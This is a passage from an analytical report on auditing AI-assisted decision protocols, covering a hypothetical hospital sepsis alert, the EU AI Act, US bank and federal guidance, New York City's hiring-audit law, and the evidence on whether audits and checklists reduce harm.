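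The Council on Criminal Justice's triggers for re-evaluation cover new uses and new populations. Its initial screening rules out systems that make decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, unless the agency can fix the problem. But the triggers do not mention a system's gradual shift from giving advice to making decisions, and an agency might not recognise this as a new use. The Council does describe such a shift in its guidance on chatbots, where it says that staff who copy a chatbot's text into a court filing without properly checking it have in effect let the machine make a professional decision.

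The hospital needs a measurable trigger for re-evaluation. Falling dismissal rates and review times are useful but inconclusive signs. Staffing is another sign, because nurses need about 27 hours a week to review the expected 160 alerts at ten minutes each. Written instructions can also be signs, such as an order set that starts antibiotics automatically or a rule that patients without an alert don't need screening.

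### A schedule for the sepsis alert

The schedule below is for the invented hospital. "Judgement" marks numbers that the hospital must choose, and "calculated" marks those that follow from its other figures.

| When | What the hospital does | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch, after each revision | Reruns the affected tests, with unseen cases for a new model | 300 sepsis patients, collected over four weeks | 300 is judgement; four weeks is calculated |
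| Every day | Checks the age of the vital signs behind each score | Investigates if under 98% are less than two hours old, two days running | Judgement |
| Every day | Reruns stored cases through the alert | 50 cases; investigates if any score changes | 50 is judgement; an unchanged model should give identical scores |
| Every week | Counts the patients who set off the alert | Investigates outside 12% to 18% | Calculated, after choosing limits of three standard deviations by judgement |
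| Every week, two weeks in arrears | Updates the CUSUM for sensitivity, using a fixed definition of sepsis in the electronic records | Investigates above 22 points | Calculated, after choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms by judgement |
| Every four weeks | Has doctors re-read patient records | 240 records, 60 of them read by two doctors | Four weeks is calculated, but from judgements about cost and drift; 240 and 60 are judgement |
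| Every six months | Tests nurses on new cases, with and without the alert | Six months | Judgement |
| Every year | Commissions a full independent audit, with at least one doctor from the previous one | 12 months | Judgement, in line with the Council on Criminal Justice |

The triggers apply from the first day. After a year the hospital will have 13 sets of re-read records, nearly as many as the 14 batches from micro1. It can then replace its guess about the drift rate with an estimate, though probably an imprecise one.

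| Trigger | What happens until the re-evaluation is complete | Judgement involved |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, threshold or alert screen | The old version stays in use | None |
| A new ward or group of patients | The alert stays off for them | None |
| New laboratory equipment, a new record system or a new definition of sepsis | Doctors re-read records every week | Weekly |
| Serious harm after a missed or dismissed alert | An independent doctor reviews the case within five working days | Five days |
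| Nurses dismiss under 15% or over 55% of alerts for four weeks | A senior nurse observes shifts and doctors review a sample of the alerts | All three numbers |
| The rota provides less than 27 hours a week for checking alerts | Managers add staff or restrict the hours when the alert is on | Ten minutes per alert |
| The alert starts treatment automatically, or staff use a low score to withhold treatment | That use stops the same day | None |
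| The yearly audit is more than 30 days late | Approval lapses and nurses return to manual screening | 30 days |

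## What laws and regulators require, and whether it is done

The hypothetical hospital wrote its own sepsis schedule. How much of it the law would require depends on the country, who runs the hospital and whether the alert counts as a medical device. Most of the rules apply to an AI system or its seller rather than to the whole protocol, and only a few require an outside auditor.

### The EU's AI Act

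The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The duties for listed uses were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were late. The new date for products is 2 August 2028.

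Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the organisation that markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment. This shows that the system meets requirements such as those on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers assess themselves for every listed use except biometrics. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the procedure, in which the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documents and development process. A company that sells a hiring tool or a credit score in the EU will therefore not need an independent audit.

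Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can also assess their own systems if they have fully applied the official standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. The provider can generally choose any notified body, much as plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority does the assessment instead.

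The sepsis alert would probably count as a medical device. If so, the EU's device law would determine who assesses it, usually a notified body, and that assessment would also cover the AI Act's requirements.

A provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The AI Act defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count.

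An unplanned retraining that made the sepsis alert less accurate would probably qualify. A new blood analyser at the hospital could ruin the protocol's performance, but it would not qualify because the AI system itself would be unchanged. The same would be true if nurses gradually stopped checking alerts before calling a doctor.

Monitoring has to catch such problems. A provider must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The Act doesn't set an interval, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template. The duty falls on the provider, but the hospital holds the records that show which patients had sepsis. Some organisations that use listed systems, including public bodies, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. This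 assessment comes closer to examining a protocol, but the organisation does it itself.

Systems on the market before the relevant date, and new copies of the same type and model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and still be selling it to new private employers in 2031 without ever doing a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives providers a reason not to update old models, although Kopanitsa found that unchanged models can lose much of their calibration within two years.

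### Banks in the United States

American bank regulators have loosened their guidance on models. The 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, called for banks to review each model at least once a year. It also advised that validators should generally be people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, and two other federal regulators issued the same text.

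Under SR 26-2, validation "generally" comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, with limits on the model or closer monitoring. There is no fixed frequency for validation, so the bank decides how often to validate based on the model's purpose, how often it changes and what data are available. The best interval depends on drift and cost, so a uniform yearly review was never ideal, but SR 26-2 doesn't explain how a bank should choose a better interval.

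The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. But it states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. A bank can do all of this in-house, as it could under the old guidance. Models from outside vendors need validation too, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

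SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which acts on its own over several steps, because both are new and changing fast. Banks have to work out suitable controls for these themselves. For example, the guidance covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants, but not a language model that reads their documents. This gap is awkward because suppliers can change such models without the bank noticing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three regulators, announces a plan to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

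Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it defines model risk as adverse financial consequences. An applicant wrongly refused because of a faulty model has to rely on other laws.

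### Medical devices and frontier developers

In the US, the sepsis alert might need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let professionals review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. An alert that shows a nurse only a score would have trouble meeting the second condition. If the software is exempt, the FDA doesn't check it before use, and the hospital's audit may be the only check.

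If the alert does need authorisation, the FDA examines the maker's evidence. The maker generally needs a new review for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, however, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. Changes within the plan don't need another application. Like the EU's exception for planned changes, this rule is about changes to the product, so a hospital still has to watch its own patients, equipment and staff.

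State laws differ in whom they regulate, as two Illinois laws show. Amendments to the state's Human Rights Act took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), they require employers to give notice about AI in employment decisions and prohibit discriminatory uses of it. They cover hiring protocols in use but don't require audits. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to have independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If the sepsis alert used such a developer's model to read doctors' notes, a good audit of the developer would reveal little about whether the alert found patients with sepsis.

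### Federal agencies and the tax service

M-25-21, a memo the White House budget office issued for US federal agencies in April 2025, comes closer than most of these rules to covering a whole protocol. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, as quoted in the National Law Review. Under the memo, AI that affects patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment is presumed to be high-impact, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. The sepsis alert would therefore probably be covered in a federal veterans' hospital, but not in a private one.

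The memo requires agencies to test such systems before deployment and write an impact assessment. According to FairNow, a company that sells AI governance software, the assessment covers the system's purpose, data quality, potential impacts, costs, a schedule for reassessment and an independent review. Each agency therefore sets the date of its next assessment. Agencies also have to monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had 365 days to document compliance, and according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, they must publicly disclose any waivers.

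The inspector general for the IRS, the US tax service, examined five high-impact AI uses that help choose which cases staff should work on. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reported in 2026 that two of the five had no documented impact assessment, and that the assessments for the other three followed guidance older than M-25-21. Four of the five had no records of data-quality testing.

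IRS staff told the inspectors that they had checked the data and found them fit for use. They may well have, and the inspectors did not show that any taxpayer was wrongly selected. But without records, nobody can tell what the staff checked or repeat the check after a change. Records also mattered because all five uses drew on a data warehouse whose web page advises against relying on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

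The memo's deadline was April 2026. The IRS adopted a policy in February, but as of July it had not received implementation guidance from the Treasury, its parent department. It introduced standard data-quality procedures on 13 July and promised to finish the assessments by November. Five uses are too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole agency, which listed 225 in December 2025. Outsiders can't easily check the rest, because 65 of the 126 active uses GAO counted in June 2025 were too sensitive for public reporting or were exempt research projects.

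### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is the clearest example of a law requiring an independent audit of a decision tool. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

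The auditor can't have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit or have a financial interest in either. These rules still let the audited company choose and pay the auditor. In an example in the city's rules, an employer asks the vendor for an audit and the vendor supplies the data.

What the auditor has to calculate is simple. The selection rate is the share of a group whom the tool selects, and the impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In the city's example, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants:

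(170 / 390) / (412 / 797) = 0.84

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The rules also require ratios by sex and by combinations of sex and race. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 doesn't set a pass mark, and as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, the law doesn't require an employer that finds a disparity to act on it.

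The audit also does not have to show that the tool works. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample, and so would look excellent, even though its choices would be unrelated to who could do the job.

Missing data can also change the result. The city's example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the figures for white applicants stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 0.84 to just under 0.8. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 real audits published between July 2023 and November 2024, and showed that many of the tools could be breaking the four-fifths rule once missing data is taken into account.

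### How many employers comply

Few employers publish audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

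These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some tracking software doesn't score or rank applicants, and the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A firm that gives a score and an interview equal weight isn't covered. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, usually out of public view, so an outsider can't tell an exempt firm from one that is ignoring the law. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this problem.

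The same freedom makes the published results hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues cite an analysis of 13 audit reports in which 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This may be because most tools treat groups similarly, or because employers with worse results decided the law didn't apply to them.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the audits. They knew of no public collection kept by the city, and some employers or auditors had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool is getting worse. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

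The city's enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined it in December 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

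The department also relied on complaints to find violations. In a test by the Comptroller's staff, 75% of calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department has agreed to improve call routing, which would help, but applicants can complain only if they know an employer used a tool. If the employer posts no notice, they may never find out. Random inspections of employers would avoid this problem.

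### Are the duties worth their cost?

The evidence from New York gives critics of such laws a reasonable case. Some employers paid for audits that few applicants could find and that didn't require any changes. None of these studies measured whether hiring became fairer. The cost fell on employers that admitted the law applied to them, while others avoided paying by deciding that it didn't. The EU's own amending regulation calls the AI Act's compliance burden "heavier than expected". The IRS findings could add to the critics' case, since the problems found were missing documents, not wrong decisions.

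Supporters can reply that New York tested a weak version of the idea. The city required employers to get an audit but not to fix the problems it found, and it rarely checked whether the audits were adequate. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a full year could in theory cost an employer about $546,500. But an employer that put its chance of being caught at 1 in 100 would expect to pay at most about $5,500. The EU blames its extra burden on delays in issuing standards and setting up authorities, not on the checks themselves, and it has let smaller firms file simplified documents. Writing down checks that IRS staff say they already perform should cost little.

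Gujarat's pollution audits partly support both sides, because they had been compulsory for years but became much more accurate only under the experiment's reforms. That suggests a legal duty to audit achieves little unless the audits are accurate and someone acts on them. No comparable experiment exists for AI, so even a well-enforced duty might cost more than it is worth for low-risk tools. For decisions about sepsis, loans or jobs, a stronger law covering fewer systems seems likely to work better than New York's approach, though this is a judgement rather than a measured result.

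### The regimes compared

| Regime | Check before use | Who does it | What forces a new check | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses, from 2 December 2027 | Conformity assessment | The provider itself; sometimes a notified body for biometrics | A substantial modification | Mainly providers, with some duties for users |
| EU AI Act, regulated products, from 2 August 2028 | The product's safety assessment, with AI requirements added | Usually a notified body | A substantial modification | Mainly product makers |
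| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | Validation, with exceptions for urgent needs | Objective experts, who may be bank staff | Nothing fixed; the bank decides | Nobody, since it is not enforceable |
| US memo M-25-21 | Testing and an impact assessment | The agency, with an independent review | The agency's own reassessment schedule | Federal agencies |
| FDA device rules | Review of the maker's evidence, unless the software is exempt | The FDA | A significant change outside an approved plan | Device makers |
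| New York City Local Law 144 | Bias audit | An independent auditor, whom the audited company may pay | One year since the last audit | Employers and employment agencies |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | No check of a user's protocol | An independent auditor of the developer | The yearly audit | Large frontier developers |

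## How far procedural proposals are from tested safety claims

Most of these laws and guidelines require organisations to take steps such as testing a system, documenting it or having a person review its output. Taking these steps does not by itself show that anyone is safer. A procedural proposal is a set of steps that is meant to make decisions safer but whose effect nobody has measured. A safety claim is a claim that a specified harm stays below a specified level for a specified use, so evidence can disprove it. An audit method is also a procedural proposal if nobody has measured whether it reduces harm.

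### Seven levels of evidence

The table gives the most that an organisation can reasonably claim at each level of evidence.

| Level | What someone has done | What the organisation may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Described | Written down the steps | The steps exist, and others can try them |
| Reviewed by experts | Asked experienced people to criticise them | These people found the steps clear and reasonable |
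| Tried on invented cases | Run made-up cases through them | The protocol handled these cases correctly, or failed in these ways |
| Tested on past data | Applied them to old records with known outcomes | The protocol would have flagged this share of those patients |
| Observed in use | Counted what happened while staff used them | Staff can carry out the steps, and harm occurred at this rate |
| Compared with current practice | Measured outcomes with and without them | Harm was lower, or no higher, with the protocol in this place |
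| Repeated elsewhere | Made the same comparison in other places | The effect holds in places like these |

The order is rough, since a large test on past data can be more informative than a badly run comparison. Parts of the same protocol can also be at different levels. For example, a hospital may have tested its sepsis model on 10,000 past patients while the nurses' review exists only as a written instruction.

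An organisation can call its protocol "safer" only once someone has compared it with current practice.

### Where some recent proposals stand

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes judging generative AI by how much it changes people's ability to reach their goals, measured over time and separately for each group of users. The paper collects 28 cases in which systems did well on standard tests but disappointed or did harm in use. These cases support the need for better evaluation, but they don't test the framework. The worked example is a hypothetical coding assistant for 5,000 engineers that helps senior engineers and makes junior ones worse. Its numbers are illustrative, so the framework is still at the "described" level. The independence grades in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* are at the same level because their predicted benefits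 come from assumed inputs.

In *ARISMA*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) offer guidelines for researchers who use AI to search and summarise scientific literature. They discussed a draft with 21 experts in video calls of 45 to 60 minutes and revised it in response. They state that the consultation was not meant to show that the guidelines work, and that the guidelines still need to be evaluated in practice. ARISMA is therefore at the "reviewed by experts" level.

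Some individual steps have stronger evidence. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a review of opioid policies in which GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles. The estimated rate of wrong exclusions was zero, with an upper bound of 5%. This result covers only one step, one model and one topic. ARISMA also requires the team to test the AI again on studies already known to belong in the review if the model, the prompt, the selection criteria or the set of articles changes.

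Kim and colleagues' third-party assurance method has gone a little further, because they found problems in real systems when they piloted it twice. In one firm, for example, managers had pushed for the tool largely to show that they were doing something with AI. But nobody knows which problems the method missed. Six outside experts also judged the method after a ten-minute presentation, so they could say only how well they expected it to work.

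Kim and colleagues describe what a real test would involve. Researchers would randomly choose which organisations use the method, help them fix the problems it finds, and track whether their systems improve more than the others'. No one has yet done this, so the evidence for the method is limited to expert review and a first look at real use.

### Do audits work?

Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, reviewed the field and found little empirical research on whether audits are effective or even feasible. According to Mökander, research had not yet substantiated either critics' claim that weak audits could legitimise harmful systems or supporters' claim that good ones would prevent harm. Mökander sees testing audits as a job for academics, because governments and technology companies both have reasons to promote them.

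Later reviews found much the same. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools, a category that includes audit procedures. Most evaluations tested whether the tools were easy to use, often in small studies outside real workplaces, and few tested whether they changed how organisations built AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that cover the system around a model as well as the model itself. About two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The review's search ended in November 2024, so it missed the most recent work.

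Some of that work tests audit methods directly. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial, made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients. In others, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk, or the prediction jumped at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age. The language model GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times. It could request predictions but could not see inside the models, and it was not told which ones had planted flaws.

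GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 24 copies three times. It found the flaw every time in 23 copies and never in the other one. Because repeated audits always agreed, they count as 24 results, not 72, and the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 80% to 99%. An ordinary program that Liu and Yang designed to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds, so the test doesn't show how well the model would find a flaw that nobody had thought of. The flaws were also large. In an underestimated group, a patient whose predicted risk should have been 20% was given a predicted risk of about 8%.

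False alarms were the main weakness. In 21 of the 24 audits of models without a planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem, so a hospital that rejected every model with a reported problem would reject nearly all of these models. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of the problems that failed were real but small. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Such an audit is useful if someone checks each report before acting on it.

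Audits can also disagree with each other. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), AI agents searched software for programming errors. Across 24 audits, they found 51 distinct errors that were not yet public, 15 of which appeared in only one audit. Three audits with the same model and instructions shared at most half of their findings. The planted flaws in the stroke models were probably easier to find repeatedly because they were so large. Code differs from a decision protocol, but the result is a reason not to treat a single clean audit as complete.

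Restricted data can make an audit unreliable even when the task is simple. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage. When they reduced or anonymised the individual records, as organisations do to protect privacy, errors in the fairness measures could rise sharply.

None of these experiments measured whether audits lead to less harm, and the evidence on that is mostly individual cases. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how IBM released more diverse training data and improved its algorithms after an outside study, Gender Shades, exposed severe accuracy gaps in commercial facial analysis. The case shows that an audit can lead to repairs, but a few well-known successes can't show how often this happens. The strongest evidence that better audits reduce harm still comes from the Gujarat pollution experiment,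 which was outside AI.

### From sound steps to a safe launch

Without direct evidence, the case for launching a protocol usually rests on an argument. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to the Council of Europe, recommends setting out such arguments as an "assurance case", which links each goal to claims and each claim to evidence. The usual argument for a launch has five premises.

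| Premise | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are sound | Expert criticism, and tests on invented and past cases | The steps overlook a fault, such as a laboratory feed that has stopped |
| Staff will follow them | Observation of ordinary shifts, including nights | Staff tick the box without doing the check |
| Following them reduces harm | A comparison with current practice | Reviewers spoil as many correct outputs as they fix wrong ones |
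| The test conditions match real use | Tests with similar patients, staff and workload | Nurses had ten minutes per alert in the test but have two on the ward |
| Nothing important has changed since | Version records, monitoring and repeated tests | The supplier changes the model but keeps its name |

The conclusion that the protocol is safe to deploy depends on all five premises. If each had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they were not independent, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

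Even if all five premises are true, they don't quite establish the conclusion, because a protocol can reduce harm and still leave more than a hospital should accept. The argument also needs a limit on the remaining harm.

Documentation tends to support the second premise better than the third. In Leslie and colleagues' assurance case, a team sets goals, acts to meet them and compiles evidence of those actions. This evidence can show that people followed a procedure, but not that following it reduced harm.

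The premises can also fail in an industry with strict audits. Davis and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in countering its errors.

### The surgical checklist

Few safety procedures have been measured as often as the surgical checklist, and the results show how hard the second and third premises are to separate. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the introduction of a 19-item list, meant to improve teamwork and make care more consistent, at eight hospitals in cities including Toronto, London, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. The study compared patients treated before and after the list was introduced, more than 7,600 in all. Complications fell from 11%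 to 7%, according to MDedge's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths*, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

In 2014, Urbach and colleagues published a much larger study from Ontario. It covered about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals and compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% decrease to a 3% increase.

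The checklist may still have had an effect in Ontario. If the small fall in deaths was real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations, a large benefit for such a cheap procedure. But the confidence interval rules out a fall of a third or more in Ontario, so the two studies disagree about the size of the effect, and a shortage of patients in Ontario can't explain the disagreement.

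One explanation is that Ontario's staff didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but a team can tick every box without pausing to talk. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued this in an editorial published with the study. In the 2009 study, by contrast, local teams had introduced the checklist and trained staff to use it. If Leape is right, the second premise was false in Ontario and the third may still be true.

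Sceptics can reply that the third premise was always weaker than it looked, because the 2009 study overestimated the benefit. The study had no comparison group over the same period, so other improvements may have contributed, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

The setting might also matter. Ontario's death rate was already less than half the starting rate in the 2009 study, perhaps because its hospitals did many of the checks anyway. But one of the eight original hospitals was in Toronto, and Haynes reported a "visible impact in every site", according to Harvard University's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009).

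All three explanations may be partly right. To tell them apart, researchers would have had to watch what teams did in the operating room and compare them with teams not yet using the checklist. Studies of human review of AI need the same observation and comparison. A log showing that a nurse clicked on every alert is weak evidence that the nurse reviewed each one, just as a ticked checklist is weak evidence that a team did the checks.

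### Rewriting a claim so that it can fail

The claim "Structured human review makes this tool safe" can't be tested until someone specifies which harm the review should prevent and what to compare it with. In the earlier example of the invented hospital, nurses' review cut false calls to doctors from 930 to 465 per 10,000 patients, but nurses also dismissed 56 correct alerts. The review therefore made the tool better at avoiding needless calls but worse at catching sepsis.

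The sentence also combines two claims. One is that the tool does less harm with the review than without it, and testing that would require some alerts to go straight to doctors. The other is that the whole protocol is safe enough compared with having no tool. The hospital could write the second claim like this:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults with sepsis in the emergency department |
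| Protocol | Model 2.3 at its approved threshold, with nurse review |
| Comparator | The same department in weeks of manual screening |
| Harm | No antibiotics within three hours of the first recorded signs |
| Limit | At most five percentage points more common than under the comparator |
| Period | The six-month pilot |

The five-point margin is a judgement that the hospital has to defend, because it would allow up to 35 more late treatments among 700 patients with sepsis. The claim also covers only delay, so meeting it wouldn't show that the alert prevents deaths.

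The on-and-off pilot described earlier, with the equivalent of about 390 independent patients in each half, could test this claim. If late treatment fell from 50% to 36%, the 95% interval for the change would run from about 21 points lower to 7 points lower, which would support the claim. If late treatment stayed at 50%, the interval would run from 7 points lower to 7 points higher. Because that interval crosses the limit, the verdict would be "insufficient evidence", and the hospital would need a longer pilot.

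### Is there time for proof?

Many developers and some doctors would object that this standard is too slow. Trials can take years, AI models change within months, and patients may suffer before a useful tool reaches them. For example, the randomised trial in Nairobi, published in 2026, tested GPT-4o, which was released in 2024.

Delaying an alert that works can lead to many more late treatments. The invented hospital sees about 325 patients with sepsis a month. If the alert would raise timely treatment from 50% to 64%, each month of delay means about 45 more late treatments. But if alert fatigue pulled timely treatment down to 48%, each month with the alert would cause six or seven more late treatments than having no alert. On these figures, launching early reduces the expected number of late treatments as long as the alert has more than about a one-in-eight chance of working.

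That is a strong argument for starting early, but it doesn't justify starting without a comparison. Switching the alert off for 13 weeks of the pilot would mean about 136 fewer timely treatments if the alert works, and about 20 fewer late ones if it doesn't. Treating 64% of patients on time instead of 48% would mean about 620 more timely treatments a year, so if the pilot exposed alert fatigue and the hospital could fix it, the improvement would soon make up for any timely treatments lost during the pilot.

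If a hospital group can train only two wards a month, most wards have to wait anyway, so choosing their order at random adds no delay overall and turns the staged rollout into a stepped-wedge trial. Haugen and colleagues (2015) tested the surgical checklist this way in two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, although the overall fall in deaths could have been due to chance. This result makes it less likely that other changes explain the whole improvement in the 2009 study.

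Most countries didn't wait for such a trial. Atul Gawande, the senior author of the 2009 study, said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing checklists, and Harvard University reported that four countries already had nationwide programmes. This was reasonable for a cheap procedure that was unlikely to do much harm. But a health service that introduces a procedure everywhere at once loses its comparison group and has only before-and-after figures like Ontario's.

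Bounded claims help when models change. The hospital has to show only that this version met its limit in one department for six months, not that sepsis alerts are safe in general. A new version then needs only the tests and the parts of the trial that the change might affect. The hospital could also run the trial on the alert and its update rules together, so that the trial could continue with a new version that passed agreed tests. The result would then be an average across the versions used, and a later version could still be worse.

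Mondal and Bhardwaj answer the objection differently, arguing that the cost of evaluation should be compared with the cost of the harm it prevents. This is fair, but it leaves out the harm from delaying a good tool. Their 28 cases are all failures, so they can't show how often a demand for more evidence would hold back something useful. Mondal and Bhardwaj also suggest using simulated users to predict long-term effects in days. They concede that the simulations may share the blind spots of the system under test and would first calibrate them against data from real use, which somebody still has to collect.

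The amount of evidence required before an AI-assisted protocol goes into use should depend on how quickly staff can detect its mistakes and whether they can undo them. A hospital using a sepsis alert learns within two weeks whether a patient had sepsis, and it can switch off a faulty alert the same night. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan may never find out, so it would learn little from early use unless it also lent to some randomly chosen applicants whom the system would have refused.
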